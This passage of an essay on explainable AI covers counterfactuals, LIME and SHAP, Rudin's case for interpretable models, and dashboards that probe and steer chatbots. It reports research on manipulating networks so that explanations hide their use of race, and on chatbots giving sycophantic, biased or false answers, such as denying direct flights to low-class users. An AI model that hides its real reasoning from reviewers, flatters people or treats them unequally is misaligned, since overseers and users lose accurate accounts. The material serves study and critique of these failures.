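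They tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights. When they searched for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average, the first search gave impossible values, such as a race of −0.3, because the data coded white as 0 and Black as 1 and the search treated the code as an ordinary number. Once they allowed only 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. A counterfactual that changes race shows that the prediction depends on race, but one that leaves race alone doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

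A counterfactual leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Tom's sentence doesn't mention his income, although low debt would not have been enough without it. It also omits that someone with neither advantage would need both changes. A model with more features may have dozens of true counterfactuals for the same refusal, some useless to the person, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. Their definition also holds every other feature constant, but people may have to spend their savings to pay off a debt.

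### Why a partial answer can be a good one

When Tom asks why the bank refused him, he probably means why it refused him instead of approving him. Philosophers call such questions contrastive. In a 2017 survey of social science research on explanation, the computer scientist Tim Miller drew AI researchers' attention to them and argued that people want a few selected causes rather than the complete list.

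This answers part of Burrell's complaint that short explanations are incomplete. Tom is asking only what separates his case from an approved one, which is a much narrower question than why he scored exactly 0.50. His debt is part of the answer. His income raised his score, but an approved applicant has a high income too, so it doesn't separate the two cases. The designer can reasonably leave out such factors, as long as the contrast is the one Tom had in mind. If he suspects that the bank treats people from his neighbourhood worse, he is asking about a different contrast, and the sentence about debt doesn't help him.

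A harder complaint is that post-hoc explanations are false as well as short. LIME's formula works differently from the bank's model and sometimes gives a different score. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalization objection, because the explanation resembles the reasons a person makes up after acting. Critics he quotes say such explanations leave people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that the simple model differs from the original and matches it imperfectly, but he rejects the inference that it probably gives little understanding.

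His reason is that science is full of useful falsehoods. Students who learn Newton's mechanics understand why objects fall, even though the theory is strictly false. Scientists also put falsehoods into their models on purpose, which philosophers call idealization. If LIME's formula is an idealized model of the bank's model, its inaccuracy does not disqualify it as an explanation.

For Fleisher, people understand something when they accept an explanation of it and can use its causal information. This is a demanding standard, close to the abilities view of Speith and colleagues. The reader who tried to predict Tom's approval from Nina's shares had a mathematically flawless explanation but couldn't use it for that purpose. The comparison with science shows that a false explanation can produce understanding, but whether a particular one does has to be checked.

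### When a falsehood helps

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, sets out how to check whether a simplification makes a difference, starting with two examples. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions have almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related. A physicist can put the interactions back into the equation and see that the extra terms become almost zero under these conditions. In the second example, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution in 2021 that assumed, to save computing time, that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification did make a difference, because it shifted blame from motorways to farms, so it had to be dropped.

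Sullivan borrows a theory on which a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Suppose an explanation of a loan model's decision includes income and debt and treats everything else as irrelevant. A researcher could test it by removing the supposedly irrelevant features from the application, alone and in combination, and checking whether the decision changes. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to LIME or SHAP. The more common test compares the outputs of the simple and complex models, and in one study that Sullivan cites, the best method's outputs matched the original model's only about 85% of the time. Even matching outputs wouldn't be enough, because two models can produce the same decisions using different features.

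Which details make a difference depends on what the explanation is for. Nina's shares leave out how her advantages reinforce each other. If she only wants to know whether her income counted for more than her debt, the omission does no harm. But for Tom, who wants to know whether his income is enough, this interaction is the one thing that matters. An idealization also holds only within a certain range. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and switch to another equation. Similarly, a reader of LIME's formula would need to know how far from Nina's case it can be trusted.

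Readers also need to know that they are looking at a simplification. The gas law rarely misleads physicists because they know where it departs from the truth. A bank's customers have no such training, and a bar chart usually comes without a warning that it is a simplification. Paterakis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that post-hoc methods often fail to give non-experts accessible or meaningful explanations. Sullivan thinks both feature attribution and counterfactuals risk failing as idealizations, and suggests testing whether users understand an explanation's purpose and limits.

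Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, had already argued that understanding should be the goal, but held that explanations of present-day AI models are too unlike scientific explanations to belong to the same kind. One difference is that the gas law describes gases, whereas LIME's formula in the loan example describes another model. In one respect this makes the explanation easier to check than a scientific theory, since the bank can run its model on as many cases as it likes and count how often the formula disagrees with it. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that LIME can estimate its own faithfulness and show the figure to the user. The disadvantage is that even a perfect explanation of the bank's model would not explain the borrowers.

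Scientists who use machine learning to make discoveries face the same gap. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, draws on recent biomedical work to argue that approximate explanations can give scientists justified understanding and new hypotheses when they form part of ordinary scientific practice. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that even if a model is reliable and the explanation is faithful to it, claims about the world don't follow automatically. Both can be right, because a hypothesis still needs testing. Tom's explanation shows that low debt would raise his score, but it is no evidence about whether people with low debt repay because their debt is low.

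### Different methods, different explanations

Two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had run into this. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that conflicted over whether a bankruptcy had made refusal more or less likely.

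The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. They measured how many of the top features two explanations shared, and whether those features came in the same order and pointed in the same direction. The explanations differed more for data on 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 features, than for data on criminal defendants, which had seven. They differed severely for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

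Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the answers, the data scientists either gave an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they didn't know. A lay user is in a worse position, because the bank will normally show only one explanation and the user won't know there were others to choose from.

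Defenders can reply that the methods often answer different questions. Even a single method can do so, depending on its starting point. Tom's score is 0.50. If the method starts from an applicant with neither advantage, Tom's income gets a share of 0.20 and his debt gets zero, because his debt is the same as that applicant's. If it starts instead from the average applicant, and a quarter of applicants fall into each of the four groups, the average score is 0.50, and Tom's income gets +0.125 while his debt gets −0.125. His high debt now cancels out his income, though neither he nor the model has changed. Both answers are correct, but each is incomplete unless the bank also states the starting point.

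This reply explains only some of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on a simpler kind of model, and they suggest that complex models may lead different methods to different false explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that the methods agree more, which would let developers control the amount of disagreement. That would spare users some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

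### When the shares don't predict the model's behaviour

Paying off his debt would raise Tom's score by 0.30, but debt's share of zero makes it look as if debt doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how general this problem is. Its main result covers SHAP and other methods that are both "complete", meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and "linear", meaning that features which don't interact get the shares they would get on their own.

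Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, no rule based on the features' shares alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the score. A share depends on how the model treats the baseline cases as well as how it treats people like Tom. Any share can therefore occur with any behaviour close to Tom's case, because the model's behaviour far from his case can be adjusted to produce that share. Two models can give income the same share even though the score rises with income in one and falls in the other.

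A theorem about the worst case needn't apply to the models people build, so the researchers also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. On almost all of them, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at finding features the model was sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data like a bank's, but every method was near chance on images.

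For a linear model such as the mileage formula, however, all of these methods recover the behaviour exactly. SHAP's defenders can also fairly say that it was designed to divide credit, not to predict what happens when a feature changes, but experts use it for prediction too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

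They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. This can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, testing whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels, with better than 90% sensitivity, takes roughly 20,000 runs, though the bank's example needs only four. Their advice is also a reason to give someone in Tom's position counterfactuals rather than shares, because a counterfactual comes from running the model on the altered case. A counterfactual can be unhelpful or badly chosen, but if the search has worked, it correctly describes what the model would do.

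### Explanations made to look harmless

The failures described so far were accidental, but a provider might also want an explanation to fail. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) started with an income-prediction network whose explanation showed heavy reliance on race and sex. They altered the network so that the explanation no longer showed this, with almost no change in the network's accuracy. In similar experiments with image classifiers, fooling one explanation method often fooled others as well. Sullivan reports that Slack and colleagues hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP in 2020, and found in 2021 that some methods of searching for counterfactuals can also be manipulated.

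Because explanation methods disagree, a provider could run several and publish whichever explanation looks best, without changing the model. Sullivan calls this explanation hacking and notes that it can mislead users even when the explanation is sound as a simplification. It would also be hard to prove, because each explanation might be a correct answer to some question.

The best defence is to check the explanation against the model's behaviour. A regulator who can run the model could submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in race and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the model is using race, whatever the bar chart shows. Heo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could not detect the bias, but the regulator they imagine sees only the altered model and its clean explanation. Tom can't run such a test, because the bank gives him only one decision and one explanation.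 He has to trust the bank that the explanation fits the decision.

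## The case for using only models people can read

Tom would not have to trust the bank's explanation if the bank's model were short enough for him to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can read instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She limits the argument to decisions that can do people serious harm, and isn't very concerned about black boxes that pick online advertisements.

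### Why Rudin distrusts explanations of black boxes

The core argument is that if an explanation matched the black-box model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it doesn't match in some cases, it is wrong about some people, and readers can't tell whether they are among them. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A tenth of the people who receive it get a false account, and she concludes that recipients can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

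Rudin argues that an explanation can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear model can use race to approximate a score that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not use race, and would call approximations like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

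She also has practical complaints about COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people filling in the form get 1% of the answers wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Some may not know they should, but they would see the omission at once in a model they could read.

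### Three rules for predicting rearrest

A team that included Rudin looked for the best short model for the same task. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used the records that ProPublica had collected from Broward County, Florida. One of their rule lists predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years:

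1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule doesn't apply to a man of 22 with two prior offences, because he is over 20. The second does, so the list predicts arrest and the remaining lines don't matter. He can see that the prediction would have been "no arrest" if he had been 24 or had only one prior offence, so he needs no separate method to find these counterfactuals.

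The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program learned it from the data by making this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must remove errors in at least 0.5% of cases to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so the program calculates the lowest total that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If that total can't beat the best list so far, the program drops all the extensions. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from the same candidate rules has a lower total on the training data. Rudin reports that this took less than a minute for Broward County.

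Angelino and colleagues ran ten rounds of testing, each time holding back a tenth of the data. Lists like the one above were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. The results varied by much more than half a point from round to round, so the two were about equally accurate. Eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, did about as well, so every method was wrong about roughly a third of the people.

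The comparison with COMPAS is the best-known part of this work, but it is odd evidence against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could read the model if its owner published it. Its opacity is therefore the kind Burrell traced to secrecy. The tie with COMPAS shows that paying a licence fee and asking 130 questions gave no extra accuracy here. The tie with random forests is better evidence on whether complexity helps.

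Point scores are another readable form, and doctors have built hundreds of them by hand. A program that Rudin helped to develop produced one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for having at least two prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. It also adds a point each for a longer arrest record and for an arrest under a local ordinance. If neither of these applies to the man of 22, he scores 2, a risk of 73.1%, while a score of 1 would mean 50%. A judge who knows a relevant fact that the score omits can at least see what the score already counts.

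### Many models fit the same data

Rudin expects readable models to work in many other areas because of what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Limited data usually fits many models about equally well, so the set may be large. If it is also varied, she argues, it probably includes some models that a simple model can closely approximate. She presents this as a theory that would explain why such different methods so often perform alike, and she doesn't claim that it holds for every dataset.

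The ten rounds of testing on the Florida data show the effect on a small scale. In seven rounds, the best list predicted arrest for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences. In the other three, it also predicted arrest for those aged 23 to 25. A man of 24 with two prior offences would therefore get "no arrest" from seven lists and "arrest" from three. Rudin sees the choice among accurate models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. But the man's prediction then depends on a choice the data did not settle. His lawyer could discover this by comparing the lists, which would be much harder with two random forests.

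In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable model that adds up contributions from the features, and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes had no advantage on these data. In an earlier project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. Reading the models exposed faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly, and the readable models ended up the most accurate.

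Many researchers nevertheless assume that accuracy requires complexity. DARPA's 2016 call for research on explainable AI illustrated the trade-off with a chart that had no units on its axes and, according to Rudin, no data behind it. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), written with a colleague, she complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

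### Where readable models keep up

The best evidence concerns tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a spreadsheet of loan applications. *XNNTab* (2025) compared two old readable methods with XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many small decision trees. The readable methods were single decision trees and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the one in Burrell's spam filter. On five of the seven datasets, the better readable method scored within 0.05 of XGBoost on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other two datasets, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower.

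Newer methods can narrow such gaps. *XNNTab* proposes a neural network that uses sparse autoencoders to make its workings readable. It was within 0.01 of XGBoost on the dataset with the largest gap and 0.06 behind on the other. Someone still has to work out what its learned features mean, so it is harder to read than a list of rules about age and prior offences. An explainable boosting machine is easier to follow because it learns a curve for each feature, showing for example how risk changes with age, and adds up the values. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that it is competitive with XGBoost and random forests on several standard datasets, though the benchmark comes from the documentation of the software that distributes the method.

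*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a larger comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets, found that explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. Methods that force a model to stay small took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models can need more computing and expert time, but thinks this burden is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in court or in a hospital.

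Some loss of accuracy does seem common. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 tasks from drug research, in which black boxes were more accurate but by a limited margin. A limited margin can still matter, since one percentage point of accuracy is 10,000 decisions for a lender with a million applicants. On tabular data, then, the evidence suggests that the loss from using a readable model is often small but occasionally large, and that its size is unknown until someone has tried one.

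Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing, so a short list of pixels wouldn't explain anything. Rudin and her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. But an ordinary many-layered network still calculates the similarities, so a viewer who sees one throat matched with another can't tell whether the colour, the texture or something else produced the match.

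The claim is untested for language. Rudin's examples do not include a model that writes text, and nobody has built a chatbot that matches current ones and whose workings a person can follow from input to output. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly describes simple additive models as competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets, and deep neural networks as generally better where data are plentiful.

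### Does the dilemma prove too much?

If people should not trust an explanation that misdescribes a black box in one case in ten, it is hard to see why they should trust the rule list, which is wrong in about one case in three. A defender of Rudin can answer that no known model predicts arrests much more accurately than the list, whereas a court can avoid the explanation's errors by using a readable model instead of a black box.

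This answer works only if an equally accurate readable model exists. The evidence that one exists is good for loan applications but poor for chatbots. Where there is no readable alternative, people must choose between an imperfect explanation and none, and Fleisher's defence of useful falsehoods still applies.

The dilemma also wrongly assumes that every explanation tries to imitate the whole model. "With low debt, you would have been approved" is true of Tom's case, but it couldn't replace the bank's model. Rudin separately objects that the most useful statement of this kind names the change that is easiest for the applicant, and the bank doesn't know which change that is. Tom may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to pay off his debt. With a readable model, he could work out all his options and choose. That is a good reason to prefer readable models, but it doesn't make the counterfactual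 untrustworthy.

Rudin concedes a good deal to the other side when she writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed a fault in a neural network for reading X-rays. The network had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A developer looking for faults can use an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because further tests will show whether the suspicion was right, but a defendant usually can't run those tests.

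### Readable rules can still be bad rules

The Florida rule list doesn't mention race. Even when Angelino and colleagues let the program use race in one set of experiments, none of the best lists did. Yet their lists wrongly predicted arrest for Black people much more often than for white people, as COMPAS did. They suggest this is likely because Black people in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on record, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white people. A criminal record also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, so prior offences may be a poor proxy for what someone will do. The arrests that the list predicts may be a poor proxy too, because some crimes never lead to one.

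The researchers reply that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it. This is a strong argument for the rule list. A lawyer can object in court that the first rule counts a 19-year-old's sex against him, since a woman of 19 with the same short record would get the opposite prediction. But people can read a rule without finding a justification for it, as they could with the word weights in Burrell's spam filter. Angelino and colleagues themselves warn against using their lists to make policy, because the lists don't identify causes or weigh the harm of a wrongful detention against the harm of a wrongful release.

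Few readable models are as easy for a lay person to use as this list. An analyst may be comfortable with thirty weights or curves, but a person refused a loan sees only a page of statistics. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of public policy models in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. Finding out whether lay people do better with readable models takes experiments, such as those in which people estimated apartment prices with a model's help.

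Rudin suggests a way to give each person a short reason even when the whole model is long. A lender's model could consist of hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One rule might refuse anyone who has recently missed a payment and has missed payments on a high share of their accounts. If that rule applies to an applicant, the lender can show them that rule alone as a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. The applicant may still not learn how to get the loan, though, because other rules may apply too.

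### Who would pay for three rules?

Rudin thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but it could hardly charge for a list that a judge can apply without a computer. A firm with a simple secret model also has a reason to complicate it, since competitors could otherwise work it out. And the firm doesn't suffer from the model's mistakes the way the people it scores do. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air quality as "good", based on a private company's model, while other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars.

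Some owners argue that keeping their models secret protects them from gaming. Rudin replies that a well-designed score would reward only real improvement, so people could raise their credit scores only by becoming better borrowers. That may be possible in lending, but it is less convincing for spam, because a spammer can delete the word "please" from a message and still send spam.

She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A public body or charity could pay the developer a lump sum and release the model to everyone. A milder rule would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

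The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who led investigations at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch until 2026, revived the idea of a ban in his newsletter, Gargant'IA, in November 2026. His article, *L'IA n'a pas besoin d'être une boîte noire* ("AI does not need to be a black box"), restates the dilemma and says that nobody has solved it since. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes it at length. Kayser-Bril complains that some specialists now study users' psychology to make black boxes inspire trust rather than deserve it. He argues that legislators could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Like Rudin, he thinks the problem is commercial, because nobody will pay for a model that is just a few conditions they can apply in their heads.

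A law of this kind would have to define equal performance. Half a percentage point is clearly a tie in the Florida data, where results varied more than that between rounds, but a large bank might measure the same difference precisely and count it as worse performance. Someone also has to look for the readable model, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to look hard. The milder rule has the same weakness, because a company could put less effort into tuning the readable model, as Rudin observes researchers often do with methods they want to beat. Outsiders could test COMPAS against a short list because ProPublica had published the records. They would need a bank's loan records to do the same for the model that refused Tom.

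## The case for interfaces that show and control a model's behaviour

Chatbots have no readable equivalent, so another approach is to leave the model as it is and improve the interface between it and the user. Most drivers could not explain how an engine works, but they manage with a speedometer, a fuel gauge, a steering wheel and pedals. These form an abstraction layer between the driver and the machinery. A learned system could likewise show users a few readings of what matters to them and give them a few controls for changing it.

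This approach requires less of people than the others. In Speith and colleagues' terms, users need to be able to judge an output and intervene, but not to explain the system. The comparison with cars is imperfect, though, because engineers understand engines well enough to know where to connect a gauge, and drivers find out whether the fuel gauge is right whenever they fill the tank. With a chatbot, developers may not know where to connect a gauge, and users may not find out whether it is right.

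### Summary first, detail on request

A designer with a working gauge of a model's behaviour still has to decide how much detail to show users. One option is progressive disclosure, which gives everyone a summary and shows the detail to those who ask for it. A print window does this when it shows the number of copies and keeps the other options behind a button.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, argued for this after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It adds up weights for up to 600 words, much as Burrell's spam filter does. One version showed only a gauge that moved as the person typed. The other also coloured each word according to its effect on the total.

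People expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate before they tried either version. After 74 people had used both, exactly half preferred each. Some found the colours distracting. Others lost trust in the program when they saw how it treated particular words. For example, one person had written about feeling isolated, and the program marked "isolated" as unimportant.

The plain gauge hid such mistakes. Both versions used the same model, which had an average error of about 16 points out of 100, but nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge said they did so because it took the context of their writing into account. The program couldn't do this, but they assumed it could because they had less to look at.

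For the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed students. Half of them saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The detail puzzled several people. Some could not see why "I" counted slightly towards a bad mood, although research links frequent use of the word to low mood. One student saw more green words than red and wondered why the gauge leaned towards negative, then worked out that "upset" outweighed several mildly positive words. Springer and Whittaker concluded that a system should let people start with a simple rule of thumb and refine it when they have a reason to.

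Progressive disclosure is limited because people usually look at the details only when something surprises them. In these studies, they looked closely when a rating clashed with their expectations. If two errors cancel out and the gauge shows a plausible 60, users have no reason to press the button. An abstraction layer therefore helps least when the hidden part goes wrong but the summary still looks plausible.

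### Reading a chatbot's guess about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an early dashboard of this kind built for a chatbot. Next to the conversation, it shows the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, each with a confidence percentage. All four start as "unknown" and change as the user types.

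The chatbot, an open model from Meta called LLaMa2Chat-13B, doesn't store these guesses as words. At each layer of the network, its activity for one token is a list of 5,120 numbers. Chen and colleagues looked for the guesses there with linear probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's internal activity. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

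probability = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activity numbers, θ is the list of the probe's weights, and x · θ is the total. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activity numbers, 3 and 1, and a probe for "female" had the weights 0.6 and −0.8. The total would be (3 × 0.6) + (1 × −0.8) = 1, which σ converts to 0.73, so the dashboard would show 73%.

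Training the probes required thousands of conversations with users whose attributes were known. No suitable collection existed, so the researchers had language models generate one, for example by writing a chat between an assistant and a male user. To train the gender probe, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained the probe on the network's activity at the end of that sentence. The best probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time on generated conversations held back from training.

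Real users are probably harder to classify than the users in the invented conversations. The researchers instructed the language models to make each conversation reflect the user's gender, which encourages stereotypes. They also had to drop a non-binary category because the models conflated it with sexual orientation.

### Changing the guess

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the guesses affected the answers, Chen and colleagues changed the activity while the chatbot was writing:

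new activity = x + N × v

The vector v is another list of 5,120 numbers. It points in a direction such as "female", and N sets how far the activity moves in that direction. In the two-number example, let v be the probe's weights and N be 2. The activity changes from (3, 1) to (4.2, −0.6), the probe's total rises from 1 to 3, and the reading goes from 73% to 95%. When a user pins an attribute, TalkTuner makes this kind of change in ten layers, with N set to 8.

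For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the chatbot answer each question under two opposite settings and asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the settings. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing, so the added vector changes what the chatbot writes.

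However, Chen and colleagues got these results with vectors from a second set of probes, trained on the activity at the end of the user's own message, because vectors from the probes that display the guesses worked less well, at 80% to 93%. The display and the control therefore use slightly different signals from the model. Pinning "male" changes the answers, but that doesn't prove that an unpinned reading of "male" was affecting them to the same degree.

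Some changes went well beyond tone. When the researchers asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When they set the user's class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### What 19 people found with the dashboard

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to use TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. All had a college degree, and nine had doctorates. After six turns, TalkTuner's readings of age, gender and education matched what people had reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they matched 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The researchers did not ask people about their social class, so they could not check TalkTuner's reading of it.

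The 78% accuracy is less impressive because the participants were so alike. At least 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A display that showed "adult, college-educated, female" to everyone would have been right more than 80% of the time.

A dashboard should be judged by whether it matches the chatbot's internal state, not by whether it describes the user accurately. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The reading was wrong, but it apparently reflected what the chatbot had assumed about him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. A dashboard is especially useful in such cases because it explains a strange answer and lets the user correct it.

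Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, set class to low, and got an 8-day itinerary. Others got shorter answers when they lowered the education or class setting, and three got more detailed answers when they set gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile. A single shortened itinerary can't show how often the chatbot treats people this way, but lay users had found something for specialists to investigate that the researchers had not thought to look for.

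People liked the dashboard, and on average rated their wish to see the chatbot's model of them at 6.11 out of 7. Five found it uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Trust in the chatbot rose in some cases and fell in others. Ten people linked their trust to whether the chatbot's model of them was accurate, and discovering stereotyped answers often lowered it. The group was small and well educated, so this is only a hint, but designers should want trust to fall when a display reveals a problem.

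### Forecasting a chatbot's personality

Many services now let people create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. An instruction to "be supportive" may produce a chatbot that agrees with everything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display meant to warn people of such behaviour before they start chatting.

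It covers eight scales, including empathy, formality, toxicity, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). For each, the researchers had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to show its opposite. They averaged the network's activity over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a persona vector, a direction in the network's activity that goes with the trait.

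When someone writes a system prompt, the program takes the activity at its last token, a, and measures how far it extends in the direction of the persona vector, b:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The symbol ‖b‖ stands for the length of b, and dividing by it stops a longer b from producing a higher score. If a is (3, 1) and b is (3, −4), then a · b is 9 − 4 = 5, the length of b is also 5, and the score is 1. The program rescales the scores so that people can compare traits, and draws them as a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

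To test the scores, the researchers had another model write system prompts that aimed for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that a straight-line fit to the intended level accounts for. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and for encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The scores therefore matched the intended levels least closely for some of the traits that users most need to know about.

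Even 0.90 shows only that the score follows the instructions in the prompt, not that the chatbot behaves that way over a long conversation. Karny and colleagues also found that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, which is a fault in the measure.

### More trust without better prediction

Karny and colleagues then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Before seeing any scores, everyone predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. The researchers split each scale into its two ends and excluded "toxic", which never showed up in the scores, leaving 15 traits to compare. People misjudged 11 of them. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and factual, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

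The researchers take this as evidence that people need such a display. But they counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from the display's score. "Honest" and "factual" are the opposite ends of the sycophancy and hallucination scales, where the score was least reliable, so some of the error could come from the display's scores rather than people's predictions. People's predictions did rise and fall with the scores on all 15 traits, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, though not of how much more.

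About half of the participants then saw the display, and the rest went straight to chatting. The display did not measurably change what people did. Both groups tried about 1.6 prompts on average and ended up with similar chatbots. Those who saw the display were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behaviour, but they trusted their chatbots more (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7) and rated the display's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7.

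If the display did raise trust, that is worrying, because people trusted a chatbot more when they had not improved it and did not feel more able to predict it. A confident-looking chart may reassure people just by being there, as Burrell feared short explanations might. The extra trust could be harmless if the chatbots deserved it, and they may have, since a supportive companion was easy to build. But the study gives no evidence that people trusted good chatbots more and bad ones less, as TalkTuner's users seemed to.

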